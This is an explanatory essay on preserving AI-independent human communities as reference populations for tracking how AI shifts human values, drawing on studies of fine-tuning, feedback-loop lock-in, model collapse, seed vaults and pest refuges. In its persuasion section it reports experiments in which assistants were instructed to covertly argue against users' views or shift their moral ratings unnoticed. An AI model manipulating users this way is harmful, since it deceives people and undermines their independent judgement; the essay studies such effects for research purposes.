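# Preserving AI-Independent Human Communities as Reference Populations for Values

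## The problem and the proposal

An AI-independent reference population is a group of people who use little or no artificial intelligence and whose values researchers measure to compare with everyone else's. The idea addresses a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Developers shape their systems using what people write and approve of. If those systems then change what people write and approve of, researchers can no longer tell from a close match between a system's values and its users' values which learned from the other. Some communities, among them the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), already restrict technology for their own reasons. But nobody appears to run a reference population for this purpose, and few people have written about the whole proposal.

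### How a language model gets its values

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text. They use a vast amount of writing, most of it by people, and in learning to predict it the model also picks up the opinions and moral assumptions it contains. Two further stages turn the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example questions with good answers so that it produces similar answers. In preference optimisation, people (or other models standing in for them) compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind.

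Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that those human ratings are not the main source of a model's values, contrary to the usual short account. They asked small open models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each of the three stances.

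The example answers caused most of the change in the models' stances, and did so quickly. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, it hardly became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15. Preference optimisation usually changed less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets take nearly the same stances, though one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Preference optimisation did shift the models' stances when the researchers built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values.

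Both of those example sets contain machine-written answers. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the new models picked up their neutrality from its cautious style. So part of what a model learns as human values may come from an earlier model, even before any users have changed their minds.

### How a model changes its users

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking, for a median of 14 minutes, with a partner who might be a person or an AI. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and spent about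 eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, the shift the AI produced had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the shift the human persuaders produced was too small to detect.

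Those conversations had to be arranged and paid for. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a working assistant. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant in one randomly chosen group began to argue quietly against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question, which is within the margin of error. In another group, one open conversation on the subject moved attitudes by 21 points. Openings were rare, and four in ten of the targeted users never met the argument. Users who met it more often were no more persuaded,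 but they rated the assistant as slightly more biased.

This is reassuring about a company that wants to slip one opinion into millions of chats. It is much less informative about slow change through ordinary use, because the comparison groups used AI too. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of a secret instruction among people who all had everyday AI use, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared their persuaders with a harmless ChatGPT conversation. If everyday use by itself shifts people's outlook, both groups shift together and comparing them won't reveal the change. To detect it, researchers need a comparison group of people who do not use AI.

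Opinions on policy are also not quite values, and the evidence on moral judgement is thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how wrong various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Ratings did not change for cases discussed with a neutral chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they probably did not notice that one was trying to influence them. The sample is small, and only 26 people had any low ratings to raise. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards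 the middle when people are asked again, which would look like the chatbot's intended effect. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out, but the neutral cases could not have revealed such a drift because their ratings started near the middle on average. The experiment needs repeating on a larger scale before anyone relies on the size of these effects.

### Why asking AI users is circular

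Suppose a developer tests whether its model shares the public's values by asking both the same questions. When asked how much grown children owe their parents, the public's average answer is 40 on a 100-point scale and the model's is 60. Three years later, the public's average is 57 and the model's answer is still 60. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 3, so the developer's measure shows a large improvement in alignment, even though only the public's answer changed. The gap would also be 3 if the model had moved to 43 and the public had stayed at 40.

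In this example, the earlier survey is enough to find the answer. Often it will not be, because people change their minds for many reasons besides AI, and new questions (perhaps what people owe to AI systems) have no earlier survey. A larger sample only measures the shifted opinion more precisely. Asking users whether they approve of the change does not help much either, because they judge it by their changed values. The same problem applies to the people who write example answers or rate outputs, if they use AI as much as everyone else.

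*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the cycle as a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, reinforce them and then learn them again. It conjectures that the loop ends in lock-in, with false beliefs so dominant that they hardly change. A change in belief that comes through AI is not necessarily for the worse, since people may have met a good argument. But someone has to know that the change came through AI before they can ask whether it was good.

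### Four jobs for a reference population

The proposal is to keep some people away from AI influence, or to find people who have already avoided it, and to use their values as an outside check. These people are holdouts. Their exposure is the amount of AI influence that reaches them, either through their own use of AI or indirectly through a neighbour or a newspaper. Exposure has to stay low. Insulation is the set of rules and barriers that keep it low, and leakage is the influence that gets through anyway. An outside check can serve four different purposes, and a group that suits one may be useless for another.

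The least demanding use of a reference population is to warn that values elsewhere have begun to change in a way that its own have not. A few hundred people may be enough if the change is large. They need not resemble the rest of the country, because the comparison measures how each group's values change from their own starting point. Several small, unconnected groups would probably work better than one large one, because any single community can change for its own reasons and cause a false alarm. Some AI influence on these groups is tolerable, though it would delay the warning.

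A baseline has to measure how far AI has moved values, which takes more people. By the standard calculation, comparing two groups with one-off surveys requires about 120 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, the effect of the single open conversation about basic income. Detecting the covert campaign's effect of 0.034 requires about 13,600 in each. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces these numbers considerably. The baseline group must also resemble the people it represents, or differ from them in ways that statisticians can correct for. And it must be strictly insulated from AI's influence, because leakage makes the measured shift too small. If a fifth of the influence reaches the group, a true shift of ten points is measured as eight.

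If the group served as a counterweight and not only as a source of information, developers would train models on its values, or public bodies would give those values some weight in their decisions, to limit how far everyone's values shift. The group's size would then matter less than how much weight its answers carry. Representativeness would become a question of fairness, because a few people would have power over the rest. Insulating the group would also be harder, because anyone who wanted to steer the models would have a reason to try to influence it. The findings of Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the group's members would achieve little by rating pairs of near-identical answers, and would have to write example answers or choose between answers that express clearly different values.

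Using the holdouts as a counterweight also makes them less useful as a baseline. Once their values reach the public through the models, the two groups may agree because the holdouts influenced everyone else, which makes the comparison circular again, in the other direction.

The last job is to serve as a reserve of values or practices that people could restore after losing them, such as a way of settling quarrels without asking a machine. The reserve has to contain what the majority may lose, so variety matters more than a fair sample of the population, which is of little use here. A living reserve must be large enough to raise a new generation in its ways and must stay insulated from AI for decades. A recorded reserve needs protection only from later alteration, though someone still has to know how to use it.

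### Deliberating apart

The closest precursor to the proposal in writing on alignment is a 2021 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted to keep deliberation separate from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean how people work out what they want by thinking, learning and talking to one another. Competition includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whatever ideas help them win, and Christiano feared that AI would speed it up until it decided humanity's values by default. He thought pausing competition was a lot to ask. He preferred to let AI systems that reliably serve their owners do the competing, and shield the owners while they deliberate at their own pace.

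Persuasion fits badly into this scheme. People need one another's arguments to think well, but the same conversations give each side a chance to manipulate the other. One remedy Christiano considered is for groups to split up and deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. By the time they meet again, however, either may have turned hostile, and the other has no easy way to find out. He suggested that they might share detailed records of their history or settle in new communities built for the purpose, but he did not expect a tidy solution. One reader of the essay imagined small, trusting groups that go on thinking well while nobody outside believes what they report. A reference population would face a milder form of this problem every time it published results, because outsiders would have to trust that nobody had manipulated its members beforehand.

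Christiano also gave an unusual role to people who change slowly. He expected explosive growth in technology, but he most trusted moral change that happens in the familiar way, as people talk, adjust their norms a little and raise children who adjust them again. He saw communities living recognisable lives as the main thread of human history, whatever happened with AI elsewhere. The idea of a reference population is similar, but its purpose is to supply evidence about other people's values, whereas Christiano's slow communities decide their own future. His communities also rely on AI for protection, while a reference population tries to keep AI's influence out.

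Christiano worried that his plan would remove a useful check on deliberation. Competition does harm, but it also means that a community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses ground to others with more accurate views. Without that pressure, the community could reach absurd conclusions with nothing to stop it. He still favoured separation on balance, and thought that people might keep some safe kinds of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

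Wei Dai, who had written about these problems for years, replied with a stronger version of the worry, suggesting that deliberation may have got as far as it did only because of competition. Dai argued that present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest or because other societies copied them to avoid conquest. Dai added that beliefs, like clothes, serve partly as signals and can drift at random as fashions do. Christiano answered that he saw little evidence of lasting decline. Neither had data to support an estimate, but Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value, while Christiano put the loss at roughly 10% from errors that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones.

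Dai replied that groups could agree to refrain from manipulation only if someone could define it and enforce the ban, and that almost nobody was studying how. Dai had argued earlier that manipulating people is easier than protecting them from it. Testing whether a person has adopted the desired values is simple, so an AI can learn to instil them. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how anyone would teach a machine to do that. One defence is to cut off all outside contact, even with other people, since they may be passing on what some AI wants them to say. Dai thought this would badly harm the moral development of whoever tried it. The designer of a reference population must likewise decide how much outside contact to allow. Contact lets influence in, but an isolated group may develop peculiarities of its own, and its differences from the outside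 world could then come from the isolation as easily as from AI.

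## How far an independent group can correct a feedback loop

A group of holdouts might be able to stop a feedback loop, or only to report that one is under way, depending mainly on how heavily people and AI systems rely on each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* makes this precise with a mathematical model.

### How double counting leads to lock-in

The model has N participants, one AI and the rest people, all estimating the same unknown number, μ. In each period, every participant makes a new observation of μ that is noisy but right on average. A person's private belief is the average of their own observations. Their aggregate belief combines this with what the AI last reported. The AI sees only the aggregate beliefs, merges them and reports the result back to everyone.

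A table called the trust matrix lists how much weight each participant gives to each other participant's belief. A weight of 0 means ignoring the belief, 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value, and 0.5 means treating it as half as reliable as stated. In the version for chatbots, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, and people do not talk to one another.

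The loop goes wrong because both sides treat what they hear from each other as new evidence. Suppose one person's first observation is too high. The AI updates on it, so its next report is slightly too high as well. The person takes that report as independent support and reports a more confident belief back, which the AI updates on again. Everyone else who heard the report does the same.

On each round trip, the AI's confidence passes to N−1 people with weight λ₂ and returns from each with weight λ₁, so it is multiplied by (N−1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is below 1, the influence of old evidence fades and new observations correct early mistakes. If it is above 1, the influence of old evidence grows exponentially while new observations add confidence only at a steady rate, so new observations eventually make no difference.

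According to the theorem, aggregate beliefs converge on μ with probability one if (N−1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, and with probability zero if it is greater than 1. (The paper prints the theorem with the symbol for private beliefs, but the proof is about aggregate beliefs, and private beliefs converge on μ in any case.) With 100 people and one AI, weights slightly above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in. A chatbot with a billion users isn't necessarily far over the threshold, because the weight it gives to each user presumably shrinks as the number of users grows.

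"False" here only means "not exactly right", and the error can be small because the AI pools many people's early observations. For 100 people, the equations give a typical error of about 2% of the noise in a single observation when both weights are 0.105, and about 8% when both are 0.2. But noise is the only source of error in the model, and an AI with its own bias could mislead people much more.

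### The evidence from simulation and chat logs

The paper also reports a simulation in which 100 agents, all run on the language model GPT-4.1-Nano, debated four questions from a Reddit forum, including whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", run on the same model, whose only knowledge was the agents' own views. Another model then placed every view on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four questions the agents' views converged near either 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg debate the agents started in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they had converged around 0.9.

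So a loop can produce agreement without new evidence, but the agents' instructions made agreement likely. They told the agents that the authority had expertise, specified how far to trust it, and forbade them to call the issue complex. The agents also received no new observations that might have corrected them.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. Messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, but messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. The trend turned downwards at each of the three switches to a newer model version in the data. Among individual heavy users, the estimated effect of a switch was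 a loss of diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Among light users, diversity tended to rise with use.

The downward turns are consistent with a feedback loop, but they have other possible explanations. A new version may be better at some tasks and attract different requests, and what people ask a chatbot about is not the same as what they believe. The evidence is early-stage, according to the paper. The paper contains no estimates of λ₁ or λ₂ for real people, so readers cannot tell from it whether today's chatbots are above or below the threshold.

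### Adding people who ignore the AI

The published model has no holdouts, so adding them is a small extension of the paper. Suppose a share h of people ignore the AI completely, while the AI still learns from them. Only the remaining people feed the AI's influence back to it, so the threshold quantity becomes (1−h)(N−1)λ₁λ₂. The paper's result for people with unequal trust supports this formula because it sums the products λ₁λ₂ over individuals, though that result assumes everyone trusts the AI at least a little.

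With N = 101 and both weights at 0.105, the original quantity is about 1.10, and h has to exceed about 9% to bring it below 1. With both weights at 0.2, the quantity is 4, and h has to exceed 75%. A small minority could therefore prevent lock-in when the loop is barely strong enough to cause it, but most of the population would have to give up AI when the loop is strong.

Reducing the AI's weight on the users would help, but increasing its weight on the holdouts alone would not, because the holdouts' evidence accumulates at a steady rate and the users' recycled confidence eventually outweighs it. With both weights at 0.2, the AI's weights on 100 people add up to 20. Lock-in stops once the users' share of that total is 5 or less, and the other 15 could go to five holdouts or to seventy-five. A very small group could therefore correct a strong loop if a developer gave it three quarters of the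 influence.

Holdouts can warn of an error even if they have no influence on anyone else's beliefs. They use only their own observations, so their beliefs approach μ whatever happens to everyone else. But the warning may be slow. Ten holdouts would need about 1,000 rounds of observations to detect an error of 2% of the observation noise, and about 60 to detect one of 8%, if the standard error must be half the size of the error. Holdouts also have to be strictly insulated from users' beliefs. A holdout who gives those beliefs even a slight fixed weight will eventually share them, because the users' stated confidence grows without limit.

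This reasoning assumes that there is a truth to estimate. There may be none about values, in which case nobody could call the holdouts accurate. Double counting would still be a problem, because a society may think that millions of people reached a moral view independently when many of them heard it from an AI system that had learned it from the others. Holdouts could show what people think when AI isn't repeating other people's views to them, but not whether they are right.

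Other models of the loop cast doubt on whether abstaining from AI helps at all. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, track the average error in society and in an AI that retrains on what society believes. Their formula gives the share of the AI's error that a regulator must filter out to stop errors from growing. Suppose people discard a tenth of all errors in each round, while talk among them multiplies errors by 1.2. The regulator must then remove 69% of the AI's error if people take 10% of their information from AI, but only 24% if they take 20%. More AI use makes this society more stable because conversation amplifies errors, and people who avoid AI depend more on conversation. A group that avoids AI would therefore be a poor check on errors if its members mostly pass on rumours.

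In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead studied how an AI should weigh different groups when it pools their beliefs. Some choices of weights reliably improve on having no AI across a range of social conditions if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none do if it updates too quickly. They also modeled a society that relied only lightly on the AI and gave a minority more than half of the weight. This made collective beliefs more accurate only when contact between minority and majority was moderate. With plenty of contact the extra weight overcorrected, and with very little contact the majority could no longer limit the minority's errors. The minority in this model uses the AI too, so it is not a reference population. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to use an insulated group as a counterweight, since insulation deliberately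 reduces the group's contact with the majority.

### A constant pull towards a reference value

The lock-in model lets growing confidence drown out the holdouts. A counterweight could avoid this by having a fixed influence. The following model is much simpler than the published ones and comes from none of them. In each period, users move towards an AI with weight a and towards a reference value r with weight b. The AI learns from the users but always differs from them by a small amount d, perhaps because of how its developer trained it. If v is the users' current value, then

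change in v = a × d + b × (r − v).

The users stop moving when the two pulls cancel, at v = r + (a/b)d. If a = 0.5, b = 0.05 and d = 0.02, users who start at r settle 0.2 away from it. Without the reference, they move 0.01 every period, so after 100 periods they are 1.0 away and still moving. In this example, a reference pull one tenth as strong as the AI's limits how far the users drift but doesn't return them to r.

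A developer could produce the same pull by mixing the reference value into the AI's target. If r has weight w, the users settle at a distance of d(1−w)/w from r, so a small weight achieves little. For d = 0.02, the distance is 1.98 when w is 1%, 0.18 when w is 10% and 0.02 when w is 50%.

The same formula shows the weakness of the arrangement, because users end up near r even if r itself drifts. Suppose the reference population's values drift by 0.002 per period in the direction the AI is already pushing. After 100 periods, the reference has moved 0.2 and the users are about 0.16 beyond it, so the users have moved about 0.36 in total. Anyone who compared only the two groups would see a modest, stable gap and miss the drift they share.

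### How much human data is enough

Researchers have studied a similar problem, model collapse, in far more detail. Model collapse is the deterioration that can follow when models learn from text generated by earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which common phrases and ideas become more common with each round while rare ones disappear. An obvious remedy is to keep human-written text in the training data. Estimates of how much is needed range from a vanishingly small share of the data to nearly all of it.

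*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most pessimistic results. In a regression problem (predicting a number from data), enlarging the training set can eventually stop improving a model even if only 1% of the data is synthetic. But for very large datasets, the lasting error in the paper's formula is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so a 1% share causes one ten-thousandth of the error that purely synthetic data would. When the model stops improving, the remaining error may be too small for most people to notice.

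Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse. Many of the alarming results came from set-ups in which researchers discarded all earlier data after each round and trained the next model only on the previous model's output. If researchers instead keep the old human text and add synthetic text to it, average error probably does not grow without limit, even if the human share falls towards zero. Schaeffer and colleagues are more worried about rare material, which they expect models to lose to some extent. For values that loss is more serious, because the views of a small minority can vanish without much effect on the average.

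A guarantee that covers rare outcomes requires much more human data. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive a ratio of fresh human data to synthetic data that keeps a model close to the human distribution as a whole. This ratio rises steeply with the number of possible outcomes. In one natural case, it becomes more than 300 times as high when there are ten times as many outcomes. Their theorem shows that this ratio is sufficient, but it doesn't rule out that a lower one would also work.

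It also matters whether developers know which data are human. Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, found that labelling the human data makes little difference as long as the human share stays above some fixed level. If the share α keeps falling towards zero, however, a batch of n samples is worth only about nα² human samples without labels, compared with nα with them. For a batch of a million samples that is 1% human, that means about 100 useful samples without labels and 10,000 with them. A reference population would have an advantage here because the origin of its answers would be known.

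The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as failure. One group asks whether more data still helps, another whether average error grows without limit, and another whether the model stays close to people on every outcome. None of this work gives a percentage that applies to values, because all of it assumes that models do not change the human source. That simplification is tolerable for text, since a paragraph from 2015 will always be human writing. It fails for values, because someone can write every word of an answer unaided and still express a view they picked up from a chatbot. The relevant measure is how much of the data comes from people whom AI has not influenced. Older writing can provide such data, but it records only what people valued at the time.

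### When the old values are the wrong ones

Holding on to earlier values has a cost of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people who each have a personal assistant. Circumstances change, and people learn from experience which values suit them. The assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards it. When circumstances change at a steady speed, the user trails behind by

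(α + λ) / (λ × w) periods' worth of change,

where α is now the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the speed at which it updates its picture of the user, and w is the speed at which the user learns from experience. With the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the user trails by 40 periods. Without an assistant it would be 20. If the pull rises to 0.5, the lag is 120 periods, but an assistant that also updates at 0.5 brings it back to 40.

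The difference was greater when Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden, extreme shock. Users under a weak pull from their assistants recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull remained stuck with values that no longer suited their situation. These users kept relying on their assistants because user and assistant still agreed.

The anchor in that model is the user's own past, which moves as the user changes. A counterweight with a fixed r would be worse. If people learn from circumstances with a weight of 0.05 and are pulled equally strongly towards r, they make only half of the change their circumstances require, and they fall further behind as long as circumstances keep changing.

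Whether slowing a change in values is bad depends on whether the new values are better. Tomašev and colleagues measure how well values fit the surrounding society and make no claim that fitting in is morally right. History includes changes that few people would want to have slowed. An independent group that held later generations to the values of 1700 would have protected slavery, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* gives as an example of a harmful belief that a society might converge on.

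A reference population can avoid this drawback only if its members keep changing their minds in response to the same events as everyone else, without AI's help. Then r moves when events give people reason to change their views, and the counterweight holds users back mainly where the AI has pushed them.

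## Living communities or stored records: what refuges and seed banks teach

Only living people can act as a counterweight whose members keep changing their minds, but stored records may be enough for some of the other purposes. The answers to a 2021 survey cost almost nothing to keep, and no chatbot can change them. Conservationists have long faced the same choice. They can freeze seeds, which then stop evolving, or protect plants in the field, where they keep adapting to new pests and weather but may die out.

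### Seeds in a vault

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, stores duplicate samples for other seed banks. One depositor was ICARDA, a research centre for farming in dry regions, whose bank in Aleppo, Syria, held 150,000 samples from more than 100 countries. Between 2008 and 2014, ICARDA sent 116,484 duplicates to Svalbard, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017).

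Then the Syrian war cut the centre off from its collection. The cold stores in Aleppo were still running in October 2015, according to an ICARDA statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Syrian War Forces First Ever Withdrawal Global Seed Vault* (2015), but the fighting had disrupted the fieldwork that a seed bank depends on. In September 2015 ICARDA had therefore made the first withdrawal in the vault's history, which comprised 128 crates holding about 38,000 samples, according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank* (2015) by Norway's Ministry of Agriculture and Food.

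Rebuilding the collection took years. Staff sowed the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco that November, harvested the annual crops in 2016 and returned 15,160 fresh samples to Svalbard in February 2017, according to HortiDaily's *Retrieval of seeds from Global Seed Vault to replace Aleppo gene bank*. ICARDA made two more withdrawals, in 2017 and 2019. By the 2019 withdrawal, it had deposited new seed for 42,729 samples, most of it grown from seed the vault had returned, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019).

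On these figures, more than a fifth of the Aleppo samples had no copy in Svalbard. The duplicates that did exist were useful because they were far from the war and ICARDA still had land and people who knew how to grow them. A written account of how a village settles its quarrels would likewise need a copy kept safe from whatever destroys the original, and people able to put it into practice.

ICARDA also withdrew old seed, regrew it, and deposited the harvest. A reference population could similarly store dated answers from its members every few years. Researchers could then distinguish what the group thinks now from what it thought when it began.

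### Refuges beside the crop

A refugium is a place where a species survives while conditions elsewhere become unsuitable. During the last ice age, oaks disappeared from northern Europe but survived in parts of Spain, Italy and the Balkans, and they spread north again when the climate warmed. Those trees survived because of where they grew, not because anyone chose them to represent the rest. A community might likewise keep its values through the AI era because of where or how it lives.

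Bt crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce proteins that kill certain insects. A few insects have gene variants that let them survive, and if every field in a district is planted with Bt crops, only those insects leave offspring. Farmers therefore plant some ordinary crops as refuges where susceptible insects can breed. Other plants that the insects eat can serve the same purpose, and entomologists sometimes call these natural refuges.

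*Governing evolution* explains how a refuge delays resistance to a crop with a single toxin. Each insect has two copies of the relevant gene, and a refuge works best when an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on the crop. Insects with two resistant copies are extremely rare at first. *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance* cites studies of two moth species in which between 0.01% and 0.1% of gene copies were resistant before Bt crops arrived. At 0.1%, about one moth in a million has two resistant copies. When the few survivors mature, most mate with the far more numerous insects arriving from the refuge. Their offspring have only one resistant copy, so the crop kills them.

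A simplified calculation shows how much the size of the refuge matters. Let p be the share of gene copies that are resistant and f the share of land in the refuge. If insects mate at random and the crop kills every insect without two resistant copies, the next generation's share is

(f × p + (1 − f) × p²) / (f + (1 − f) × p²).

If 0.1% of the relevant gene copies in a district's insects are resistant at the start, only resistant insects remain after one generation without a refuge. With a 5% refuge, resistant copies become the majority after about 60 generations, and with a 20% refuge after about 260. But if one in ten insects with a single resistant copy also survives the crop, the 20% refuge delays that majority by only about 17 generations. This is why *Western corn rootworm abundance, injury to corn, and resistance to Cry3Bb1* lists a high dose of toxin among the conditions for success,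 along with resistance that is rare at first and handicaps insects on ordinary plants. The required share of refuge land must therefore be calculated separately for each crop.

Refuges have a mixed record in the field. Farmers planted more than a billion hectares of Bt crops between 1996 and 2019. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* reports that cases in which resistance had practical consequences for pest control rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* reports that those 26 cases involved 11 pest species in seven countries. The count does not show how many cases there would have been without refuges.

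The European Food Safety Authority's *Assessment of the 2018 post‐market environmental monitoring report* attributes several cases of resistance to farmers who planted too little refuge. In the surveys it reviewed, 89% of farmers in Spain and all of those in Portugal said they had complied with the refuge requirement. Farmers may be tempted to skip the refuge because doing so protects a little more of their crop, while their neighbours' refuges still supply susceptible insects. The same could happen among holdouts, each of whom might think that a little private use of AI makes no difference to the group.

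A Bt refuge is a model for a counterweight but a poor one for a baseline, which must stay isolated. The refuge works only if insects leave it and breed with those outside, so a refuge inside a sealed greenhouse would protect nothing.

### When the living group is too small

Small populations lose variety, beginning with the choice of founders. If one person in twenty holds a certain view, a community founded by 20 people picked at random has a 36% chance of including nobody who holds it. With 100 founders, the chance is 0.6%. Biologists call this loss a founder effect, and it is likely to be worse in a real community because people who set one up together tend to think alike. Chance removes more variety in later generations, and animals in small populations also start to breed with relatives.

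The Florida panther nearly died out this way. By the mid-1990s only 20 to 30 were left, more than 1,000 kilometres from any other pumas. *Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue* (Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 years of data from 1,192 animals. Before 1995, about 85% of the panthers examined had kinked tails, and 55% of males had undescended testicles. The effective population size (the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety equally fast) was 2.7. At that size, the panthers would lose nearly a fifth of their remaining genetic variety each generation.

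In 1995 wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas into Florida's panther population. The population has since grown to more than five times its earlier size, and its effective size has reached 62. In the most recent group of panthers, 22% had kinked tails and 7% of males had undescended testicles. Other causes may have contributed to the recovery, since there was no similar population without introduced pumas for comparison, but panthers of mixed ancestry had fewer defects than those without it. *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity* found that the harmful gene variants had not become less common. The panthers benefited because they more often had two different copies of a gene.

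Managers had aimed for 20% Texas ancestry and got about 44%. The panthers stayed genetically distinct from western pumas, but the mismatch suggests that the amount of outside influence added to a community may be hard to control. A reference population that had become too uniform could admit newcomers, but most would bring AI influence with them unless they came from another holdout community. If the two communities exchanged members regularly, they would grow more alike, and researchers would no longer have two independent comparisons.

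### Text and surveys from before late 2022

Stored records avoid these troubles. They are usually compared to steel made before the first nuclear tests in 1945. Steelmaking draws in air, and for decades after the tests the air contained enough radioactive material to spoil steel for the most sensitive detectors. Detector builders looked for older steel, known as low-background steel, often from scrapped or sunken ships. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began to call earlier writing the low-background steel of the internet.

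Text from 2021 is only partly comparable to steel made before nuclear testing. Fallout declined after the test ban treaty of 1963, and new steel is now clean enough for most purposes, but nobody expects AI's influence on writing to fade in the same way. AI had also already influenced the text of 2021, since recommendation algorithms had chosen much of what people read online for years. That text can therefore serve as a baseline for the effect of chatbots, but not of AI in general.

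Surveys are better evidence than web pages because researchers choose respondents to represent a population, while web pages come from whoever chooses to write them. The World Values Survey has completed seven waves since 1981, and the latest covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 people in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). The latest wave ran from 2017 to 2022, luckily before AI chatbots were widely used. The survey's organisers reuse earlier translations of repeated questions so that a change in wording does not look like a change in values. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) describes the survey's nineteen questions about ethical values, which ask people to rate acts from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

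Repeating those questions in 2030 would show how much the answers had changed, but determining how much of the change came from AI would require a comparison with people who had lived through the same years without it.

Archivists also have to prove that nobody forged or altered a record after its claimed date. *Time Stamping: An Urgent, Neglected AI Safety Measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes cryptographic time-stamps. An archivist computes a short digital fingerprint of a file and registers it in a way that anyone can check without trusting the archivist. The stamp proves that the file existed when it was registered. It does not prove that the contents are true or that a person wrote them, and a file dated 2019 but first stamped in 2026 could be a forgery from 2025. Archivists who want this protection should therefore stamp their files soon.

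### Models trained only on old text

An archive contains no answer to a question that nobody had asked when it was made, such as whether a lonely child should have an AI companion. Some researchers have trained language models entirely on historical text, and these models produce an answer to any question. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* argues for them by noting that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed. An ordinary language model has the same problem, and telling it to pretend that the year is 1938 does not reliably remove what it learned from later texts.

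Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model on text from 1700 to 1913. ChronoGPT may be the most relevant project for a baseline from just before ChatGPT. It is a series of yearly models from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models of pre-1918 Polish, describes the series among its predecessors.

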